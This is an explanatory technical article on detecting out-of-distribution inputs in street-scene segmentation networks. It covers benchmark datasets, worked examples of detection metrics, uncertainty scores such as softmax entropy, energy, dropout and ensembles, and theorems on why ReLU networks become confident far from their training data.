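# Detecting unfamiliar inputs: where thresholds on softmax entropy and ensemble variance fail, and when contextual or learned detectors do better

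## What is to be detected and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained neural network in use receives an input unlike the data it learned from. Data that resembles the training data is called in-distribution. Detection is needed because a classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of classes, even when the right answer isn't on the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading network of the time labels a tiger *person* with high confidence.

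The usual safeguard against unfamiliar inputs is an alarm that goes off when a measure of uncertainty, computed from the network's output, passes a fixed value. How well the alarm works depends a good deal on what it is supposed to detect and how success is measured. Much of the research concerns driving, where the unfamiliar input may be an object in the lane ahead.

### From an image to a map of labels

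Semantic segmentation means giving every pixel of an image a class label. Many street-scene networks are trained for this on Cityscapes, a collection of images recorded from a moving car, mostly in German cities (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The benchmark uses 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Annotators marked a pixel *void* if they could not tell what it showed, and void pixels are left out of training and scoring.

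For each pixel, the last layer of the network produces 19 raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, and they can have any size and either sign. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. If the logits are z₁ to z₁₉, the softmax value of class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉)).

Suppose there were only three classes, and the logits at some pixel were 4 for road, 2 for sidewalk and 0 for car. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum gives softmax values of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Road has the largest value, so the pixel is labelled *road* in the label map. A two-megapixel image yields roughly 40 million softmax values over the 19 classes, and the label map records only the top class at each pixel.

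Softmax has no output for "none of these". Its values must sum to one over the known classes, so for each pixel of a sofa in the road, it divides all the probability among car, wall, road and the other classes according to the logits.

Segmentation has one advantage over object detection. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that a network that scores every pixel always produces some score for an unfamiliar object. An object detector draws boxes only around the things it finds, so it can miss an unfamiliar object and produce no output on which to base an alarm.

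### Unknown objects, new conditions and ordinary mistakes

People often speak of "unfamiliar inputs" as if they were one thing, but at least three different troubles go under that name.

An *unknown object* belongs to none of the model's classes. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for detecting such objects individually, gives a deer or a cardboard box in the middle of the road as typical cases. Under *new conditions*, familiar classes look different because it is raining or dark, or because the camera or the country has changed. An *ordinary mistake* is a wrong label on a familiar object in familiar conditions, such as a truck labelled as a bus.

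Researchers call the arrival of unknown classes semantic shift, and a change of conditions covariate shift or domain shift. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) write P for the distribution of images and labels in training and Q for the distribution in use. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes (Q_X ≠ P_X) but the set of possible labels stays the same. Under semantic shift, the set of labels changes. The network can also make ordinary mistakes when P and Q are identical.

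Unknown objects and new conditions are worth keeping apart mainly because they call for different reactions. When the object is unknown, every label the network could give is wrong, so an alarm is the only useful output. In the rain, most labels may still be right, and a network that keeps working is better than one that raises an alarm at every wet road. A detector of new conditions can still be useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes using one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept and another to flag that night has fallen and the system's performance may drop.

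The two aims can also conflict. Gao and colleagues compared networks trained to cope with new conditions against networks trained to flag unknown objects. They tested them on 200 street images with bad weather and night scenes, into which a generative model had painted anomalies. Training on recoloured and blurred images raised accuracy on the known classes from 46.9% to 48.6%, but cut average precision, a measure of detection explained below, from an already poor 3.9% to 2.1%. Another robustness method, RobustNet, improved both figures slightly but raised more false alarms once its threshold was low enough to catch nearly every anomaly. Networks trained on example anomalies made the opposite error, assigning high uncertainty to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. The conflict does not seem inevitable, but a detector has to be trained to tell the two kinds of shift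 apart. A network that the same team trained on generated images containing both kinds did well on both aims.

It is less clear how much new conditions degrade a detector of unknown objects. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports a comparison in which detectors taken from German to Indian roads raised many false alarms, and still more at night, judging by a visual check of the output maps. *ClimaOoD* (2025) reports measurements on synthetic images, which show a milder effect. All four detectors did worse in bad weather, and the largest losses, 3 to 5 points of average precision, were in tunnels and at night. The move from Germany to India may look much worse because it changes the road surface, traffic and street layout all at once.

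A detector that is good at catching ordinary mistakes can be bad at detecting unknown objects. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) note in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a network with many similar classes often spreads its softmax values over several look-alikes. Its confidence is then low because the exact class is hard to tell, even though the object is familiar. A low-confidence threshold flags such inputs, which is reasonable if the aim is to catch mistakes, but it misses an unfamiliar object, such as a tiger, that the network confidently labels a person.

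Some competitions now score these abilities separately. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports one score for accuracy and calibration (whether confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers) under disturbed conditions, and another for detecting unknown classes. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the final ranking used the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that stays low if either one is low.

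### The test sets

Most experiments take their familiar inputs from Cityscapes. The dataset has 2,975 finely labelled images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and its makers deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. "Known" usually means belonging to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes.

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) is the oldest of the common anomaly datasets. It has 2,104 labelled video frames showing 37 kinds of obstacle on the road, including a pallet and a soccer ball. Some of the obstacles are children and bicycles, which are familiar inputs for a network trained on Cityscapes, so later users often filter those frames out.

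*Fishyscapes* (Blum et al.) has three parts. Static consists of Cityscapes scenes with objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes pasted in. Web is made the same way, but with pictures newly collected from the internet, so nobody can tune a detector to them in advance. The third part is 375 relabelled frames from Lost and Found.

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) collected *RoadAnomaly*, a set of 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tires and construction equipment on or near the road.

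To build *StreetHazards*, Hendrycks and colleagues inserted 250 different 3D models into the streets of a driving simulator and rendered 1,500 test images. The dataset has its own training images and set of 12 classes. They built it because pasted objects have wrong lighting and hard edges, and a detector might learn to find the pasting. Blum and colleagues had the same concern, and included real Lost and Found frames partly to check for this.

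Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) use only real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, arguing that synthetic scenes of either sort do not represent what happens on real roads. Their anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, extends the older RoadAnomaly set to 100 images with 26 types of anomaly, which can appear anywhere in the picture. The track defines anomalies strictly, so a car in a new colour does not count because it is still a car. Because the boundaries of a class can be unclear (a rickshaw might or might not be a car), they also include an obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, with 327 images. In this track, anything on the road surface counts, known or unknown, and the scoring ignores everything beyond the road. *Anomaly* therefore also has a wider sense, which covers a known object in a place where it does not belong. The team left a further 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of its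 experiments because the change in conditions was too large.

Fishyscapes is now close to solved: *OoDDINO* (2025) reports average precision of 95.3% on Static and 93.1% on the Lost and Found part. The SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks are still in use, and the same detector can score very differently on the obstacle and anomaly tracks. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) looks for places where a general-purpose segmentation model has low confidence that it is seeing road. On the obstacle track, this method reaches 51.3% on the main pixel measure, against 15.7% for the simplest baseline, which raises an alarm when the largest softmax value is low. On the anomaly track, it reaches 14.6%, against 28.0% for the same baseline. The method only looks at the road, and many of the anomalies are elsewhere.

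### Scoring a detector on ten pixels

A strip of ten pixels is enough to illustrate all the measures in common use. In the made-up strip below, a cardboard box covers pixels 3 to 5 and a ball covers pixel 9. A detector has given each pixel an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Pixel 7 is ordinary road but has a high score, perhaps because of a manhole cover.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
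|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | road | road | box | box | box | road | road | road | ball | road |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the alarm marks pixels 3, 4 and 7. Pixels 3 and 4 are *true positives*, anomalous pixels that the alarm marked. Pixel 7 is a *false positive*, or false alarm. Pixels 5 and 9 are *false negatives*, or misses, and the other five are true negatives.

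*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous pixels caught, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. The *false positive rate* is the share of normal pixels wrongly marked, here 1 of 6. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also catches pixels 5 and 9 without adding a false alarm, so recall rises to 1 and precision to 0.8. With real detectors, raising recall generally lowers precision.

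Because these numbers depend on the threshold, researchers also use measures that cover all thresholds. *AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it equals the probability that an anomalous example scores higher than a normal one. The strip has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one anomalous and one normal pixel. The anomalous pixel scores higher in every pair except the two where pixel 7 scores higher than pixels 5 and 9, so AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

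*AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is *average precision* (AP), which ranks the pixels from highest to lowest score and averages the precision at each anomalous pixel. In the example, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AP of about the share of pixels that are anomalous, which is 0.4 here and usually far smaller in a street image. Blum and colleagues rank detectors by AP rather than AUROC because of this imbalance.

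*FPR95* is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels; lower is better. With four anomalous pixels, catching three would give only 75%, so the detector has to catch all four. That takes a threshold of 0.4, which also flags 1 of the 6 normal pixels, so FPR95 is 17%. On a two-megapixel image made up almost entirely of normal pixels, the same rate would mean about 350,000 falsely flagged pixels.

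*Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how much two regions overlap. It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, or TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. At the threshold of 0.6, the flagged pixels and the true anomalies share two pixels and together cover five, so IoU is 0.4. In ordinary segmentation, IoU is computed for each class, and the average over classes is the mean IoU.

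These measures all count pixels, so they favour large objects. The box makes up three quarters of the anomalous pixels in the strip, so a detector could miss the ball and still have a recall of 0.75, even though a driver would want to know about both. Segment-level measures instead count *segments*, connected groups of pixels that each stand for one candidate object. At the threshold of 0.6 there are two predicted segments, pixels 3–4 and pixel 7, and two real objects. The usual summary is the *F1 score*, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), with TP, FP and FN counting segments instead of pixels.

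The definition of a hit varies between papers. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) counts any overlap as a hit, on the grounds that any single pixel may be a road hazard. By that rule, the strip has one hit (the box), one false alarm (pixel 7) and one miss (the ball), so F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50.

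The SegmentMeIfYouCan rule is stricter. It computes an adjusted IoU for each real object and counts a hit only when the value exceeds a limit. The adjustment matters when one alarm covers two objects. If an alarm ran from pixel 3 to pixel 9, the plain IoU for the box would be 3/7, but the adjusted version leaves the ball's pixel out of the union and gives 3/6. A predicted segment is a false alarm when the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous is at or below the same limit. The benchmark averages F1 over eleven limits, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. With the alarm at 0.6, the box has an adjusted IoU of 2/3. It counts as a hit at the nine limits up to 0.65, where F1 is 0.50, and as a miss at the last two, where F1 is zero, so the average is 0.41. The same alarm on the same ten pixels scores 0.50 under one rule and 0.41 under the other, so segment-level scores from papers that use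 different rules are not comparable.

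## Computing the standard uncertainty scores

The anomaly scores that require the least computation use the logits and softmax values that a segmentation network already produces for every pixel. Others need extra passes through the network, or extra networks. In the formulas below, K is the number of classes, zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ is its softmax value. A higher score always means "more anomalous", so confidence measures have their sign reversed. The running example is the pixel from the previous section, with logits of 4 for road, 2 for sidewalk and 0 for car, and softmax values of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

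### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

The simplest score takes the largest softmax value and subtracts it from one:

s = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ.

For the example pixel, this gives 0.133. The score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They observed that a classifier's top softmax value tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on pictures of scenes from another dataset. The score separated the two sets with an AUROC of 95%.

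The top softmax value can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is inaccurate as a probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top value of 91%, yet the score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits usually received even higher values. A threshold therefore has to be set relative to the particular network's normal values. The separation can also be weak. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave blog posts to a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, AUROC was only 61%.

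Softmax entropy uses all the softmax values instead of just the largest:

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where a class with pⱼ = 0 contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have equal shares. That maximum is 1.10 for three classes and 2.94 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. Dividing by ln K gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which makes networks with different numbers of classes easier to compare. Within one network the division changes no rankings, so it cannot improve AUROC or average precision.

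For the softmax values (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the three entropy terms are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046. They sum to 0.112, and dividing by ln 3 = 1.099 gives a normalised entropy of about 0.10. For (0.5, 0.5, 0), the entropy is ln 2 = 0.693, or about 0.63 normalised. The example pixel has an entropy of 0.44, or 0.40 normalised.

Entropy can distinguish outputs that the maximum softmax probability cannot. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The practical difference is often small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on the softmax output's distance from uniform, which equals ln K − H(p), and its results closely tracked those of the maximum.

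### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the image

Softmax values bunch up near 1. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give a top value of 0.9999 and logits of (20, 0, 0) give one that rounds to 1.0000, although the second top logit is twice as large. ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, undoes this by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

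pⱼ(T) = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

At T = 1000, a value they used, the example pixel has softmax values of 0.3340, 0.3333 and 0.3327. The small differences between these values are still informative. When T is large, the top value is approximately (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T), where z̄ is the average logit, so ranking inputs by the top value ranks them by how far the top logit is above the average.

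ODIN also changes the image slightly. It computes the gradient of the log of the top softmax value with respect to the input x, and moves every input value a small step ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ln max pⱼ(x; T)).

The anomaly score is then one minus the top softmax value for x̃, still at temperature T. The nudge helps because confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them widens. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. (Compared with the FPR95 used for street scenes, normal and unfamiliar inputs swap roles here.)

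Perturbing the input requires a backward pass to obtain the gradient and a second forward pass on the altered image. In segmentation every pixel has its own score, so applying the method literally would require a separate backward pass for each pixel. Summing the log scores over the image first reduces this to one backward pass, but the perturbation is then no longer tailored to each pixel.

T and ε also need tuning. Liang and colleagues chose them with 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested, and report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered. But someone who doesn't know which unfamiliar objects will appear has no such images, and Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of most of their comparisons for this reason.

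### Maximum logit and energy

Later work took the idea behind the temperature further and dropped softmax altogether. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up studies found that ODIN works mainly because a high temperature brings the score back to the logits. The maximum logit score simply reads off the largest one:

s = −maxⱼ zⱼ.

The example pixel scores −4. A pixel with logits 1, −1 and −3 has the same softmax values, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it scores −1, which is more anomalous. The maximum logit thus keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

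The maximum logit is also less sensitive to ambiguity between two known classes. Logits of (4, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0) both have a maximum of 4, but their top softmax values are 0.96 and 0.50. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity occurs at the border between two objects. The difference between the scores should matter most when a network has many similar classes, and the reported results fit that. On CIFAR-10, where the classes overlap little, AUROC was about 90% with either score. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76% to 86%.

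On StreetHazards, a dataset of simulated street scenes, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5% and raised AUPRC from 6.6% to a still poor 10.6%.

Energy combines all the logits into one number:

E = −T ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1, so there is nothing to tune. For the example pixel, the exponentials add up to 62.99, so E = −ln 62.99 = −4.14, close to the maximum logit score of −4. With T = 1 the two scores differ by at most ln K, and the largest exponential dominates the sum unless several logits are nearly equal.

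Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived a relation that explains what softmax loses:

ln maxⱼ pⱼ = E + maxⱼ zⱼ.

In the example, adding the energy E to the top logit gives −4.14 + 4 = −0.14, the logarithm of the top softmax value, 0.867. On familiar inputs E tends to be low and the top logit high, so adding them cancels much of the useful signal. For example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar image and a house number top softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

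The energy score cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as normal from 51% to 33% across six datasets, again with 95% of normal images accepted. AUROC rose by only one point on average and fell on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy has a theoretical advantage, since training lowers it on familiar data and so aligns it with how common an input is. That argument is incomplete, because training for classification does not by itself determine the energy. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax values, and therefore the usual training loss, unchanged.

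### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Another way to look for uncertainty is to obtain several predictions for the same image and see whether they differ.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and collecting the outputs. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. The method, called Monte Carlo dropout, does not change the trained weights, but it requires a network that was trained with dropout.

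If pₘⱼ is the softmax value of class j in pass m, and there are M passes, the average prediction is p̄ⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘⱼ. One possible score is the entropy of this average. Another is the variance across passes, which Hendrycks and colleagues average over the classes:

V = (1/K) Σⱼ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘⱼ − p̄ⱼ)².

Fifty passes seem to be enough, at least for ordinary classification. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes that number as a reliable trade-off between quality and computation, and *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that using 50 or 500 passes instead of 200 made no significant difference. For a two-megapixel street image with 19 classes, fifty passes produce about two billion softmax values. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once, which saves much of the computation.

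Hendrycks and colleagues found that dropout variance did far worse than the maximum softmax probability on StreetHazards, with an FPR95 of 79.4% against 33.7%. It did better on real street photographs in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains were the unknown classes, with 16.6% against 24.5%. The maximum logit beat both scores on each dataset and needs only one forward pass.

A deep ensemble replaces the repeated passes with separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each network on the full dataset, with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the examples, and then average the softmax outputs. They recommend five networks. Training each network on a different random sample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model, made their results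 worse.

The formulas for the average and the variance stay the same, but m now stands for a network. Intuitively, the training data constrains the networks to make similar predictions on familiar inputs but lets their predictions differ elsewhere. Five networks require five times the training, storage and computation of a single network. Running them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation (*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, 2026).

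### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

An ensemble's average prediction can have high entropy because each member's own prediction has high entropy or because the members confidently predict different classes. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) uses a standard formula to separate these two causes.

It starts by measuring how far each member's prediction lies from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. The mean over all members is

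I = (1/M) Σₘ Σⱼ pₘⱼ ln(pₘⱼ / p̄ⱼ).

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference splits this into two parts:

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σⱼ pₘⱼ ln pₘⱼ − Σⱼ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘⱼ] ln p̄ⱼ.

The first part is minus the average entropy of the members. The square bracket is just p̄ⱼ, so the second part, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average prediction. Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I.

I is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of ensemble member. It measures how much knowing which member made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the class, and it is zero when all members give the same class probabilities. Researchers often call I *model* or *epistemic* uncertainty, and the average member entropy *data* or *aleatoric* uncertainty.

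Suppose three ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) over two classes. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. The members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.448, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.448, or about 0.245. If all three members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average and the mean of the members' entropies are both 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. An alarm on total entropy cannot distinguish these cases, but an alarm on mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, goes off only for the first.

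Mutual information and variance measure nearly the same thing when the members differ only a little. Expanding the logarithm in I around the average prediction and keeping terms up to the second order gives

I ≈ ½ Σⱼ Varⱼ / p̄ⱼ,

where Varⱼ is the variance of class j's softmax value across the members. In the example each class has a variance of 0.107, so the approximation gives 0.213, somewhat below the exact 0.245. For the milder predictions (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), both come to 0.013. The main difference is the division by p̄ⱼ. The same variance counts 25 times as much for a class with an average probability of 0.02 as for one with 0.5, whereas the plain variance score treats them alike.

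### Mahalanobis distance, a score from the features

All the scores so far use the output of a network. The usual comparison from outside this family uses the network's features, the list of numbers in an inner layer from which the last layer computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training data through the finished network and record the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around their class means. The score of a new input with features f is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

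s = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The inverse matrix measures distance relative to the normal spread. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, moving 2 units from the mean along the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while moving 2 units along the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

Much of the method's reputation comes from two additions, a small ODIN-style change to the image and a weighted sum of scores from several layers. In one test, Lee and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of house-number images it rejected. It rejected 32% with the maximum softmax probability, 55% with the distance alone, 87% with ODIN, and 96% with the distance and both additions. The distance can also be numerically unstable. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with 1,000 classes, they repeatedly failed to invert the covariance matrix.

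| Score | Forward passes per image | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy | 1 | Nothing |
| Maximum logit, energy | 1 | Access to the logits |
| ODIN | 2, plus a backward pass | Values for T and ε |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 50 | A network trained with dropout |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | Four more trained networks |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | Access to features and one run over the training data |

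### Current use and the shared assumption

Most of these scores are still used, largely as baselines for newer detectors. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, call the maximum softmax probability the simplest and most widely used baseline, and their comparison includes energy, Monte Carlo dropout and Mahalanobis distance. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats energy as an effective detector for networks that are already trained. For semantic segmentation, the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) names the maximum logit as a strong baseline. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, rates ensembles best among the methods compared on small artificial datasets. The maximum logit is a sensible first choice for adding a detector to a trained segmentation network, since it takes almost no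 extra computation and is supported by direct evidence from street scenes.

The output-based scores all assume that a model will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. If so, an unknown object will flatten the softmax values, lower the logits or make the members of an ensemble disagree. The scores measure only these effects and don't compare the new image with the training images, whereas the Mahalanobis distance compares it with a summary of them.

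The different versions of the assumption can conflict. In a short note, Andreas (2021) considers an ensemble whose members get better at giving evenly spread predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Each member's entropy rises, as it should, but the members now agree, so their mutual information falls towards zero, as with the three members that all predicted (0.5, 0.5). A more basic problem is that ordinary training rewards a network only for its answers on known classes and does not require it to be uncertain about anything else.

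## Why a network can be confident about something it has never seen

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and has two classes, A and B, with logits 2x and −2x, so the softmax value of A is 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). Every training example had x between −1 and 1, and the two classes overlapped around zero.

| Input x | Softmax value of A | Entropy | Within the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Yes |
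| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 | No |

An entropy alarm misses the unfamiliar input here and flags a familiar one. At x = 5, far from all the training data, entropy is practically zero. At x = 0, where training examples were common, entropy is at its maximum for two classes. Lowering the threshold enough to flag x = 5 would also flag every familiar input.

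The softmax value depends only on which side of the boundary x lies and how far away it is. The formula doesn't include where the training data ended, so confidence at x = 5 would be the same whether the data had stopped at 1 or at 10. The other scores computed from the logits also fail. The maximum logit is 2 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 5, so the unfamiliar input looks more normal. A temperature of 1000 shrinks the two softmax values to 0.501 and 0.505 but leaves their order unchanged. A Mahalanobis distance computed on x itself would easily detect the unfamiliar input.

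### Theorems about inputs far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens in a large family of networks. These networks combine linear operations with ReLU, the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They may also include convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

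A network of this kind divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits follow a single formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows. Under that condition, for almost any input x, the softmax value of some class at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof follows the ray that starts at zero and passes through x. Each region is convex: a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't return to it, and since the number of regions is finite, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. In this last region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls away from the others at a constant rate as α grows. Its softmax value is

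1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ)),

with the sum running over the other classes j. Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the whole expression goes to 1. The one-dimensional example is the smallest case, with rows 2 and −2.

The condition is mild, since identical rows would mean that the difference between two logits was constant throughout a region. The argument also applies to a segmentation network built from the same operations, because the logits at each pixel are a piecewise linear function of the image.

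Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs depends on how a network computes its logits as well as on the softmax. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training example xₗ. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero. The logits therefore approach zero too, and the softmax values become nearly equal, as they should for an unfamiliar input.

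*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to more measures of uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà increase one input feature without limit and hold the others fixed, as might happen with one extreme value in a patient's record. If V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, every logit keeps rising or falling linearly and softmax saturates, meaning that further changes to the input hardly alter its output. Any measure computed from the softmax values then levels off too, which they prove for the maximum softmax probability, entropy, variance across networks and mutual information. For ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, every member or pass has to meet the condition on V.

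An uncertainty measure can settle at a value that isn't low. Take three classes with logits 2x, 2x + 1 and −2x. As x grows, the softmax values approach 0.27, 0.73 and 0, and the entropy stays near 0.58. A threshold would flag either all distant inputs in this direction or none. The entropy stays above zero because the first two logits grow at the same rate. If no two logits changed at the same rate, a single network would approach full confidence, in agreement with the earlier theorem.

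To illustrate the result, Ulmer and Cinà trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The single network had wide regions of constant certainty stretching outwards from the data, except in strips along the decision boundaries, where small changes to the input still affected the uncertainty. These strips are compatible with the theorem because increasing one coordinate usually moves a point out of a strip, and a boundary exactly parallel to an axis would put a zero in V, which breaks the theorem's condition. In one of their plots, about 6% of the points had such a zero. Dropout and an ordinary ensemble also produced large regions of constant certainty.

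The theorems don't automatically cover newer architectures. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether theirs extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Many networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Their proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, but small networks with the layer also levelled off, while those without it continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. A network with bounded logits can still be very confident, since two logits that level off at 5 and −5 give a softmax value of 0.99995.

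### Photographs are not infinitely far away

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. The theorem can't explain why a network labels a photograph of a tiger *person*, because that photograph isn't just a much brighter version of a photograph of a person.

They also measured how much random noise had to be scaled up before a network was 99.9% confident about its class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the results were no longer valid images. But when they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, each of the four networks tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. A network can therefore be confident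 about meaningless images even when their pixel values are valid, although a street camera is unlikely to record rescaled noise.

Ordinary unfamiliar photographs gave a milder result. The CIFAR-10 network's top softmax value averaged 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms. Confidence fell, but a threshold set to accept 95% of the normal images still accepted 78% of the house numbers.

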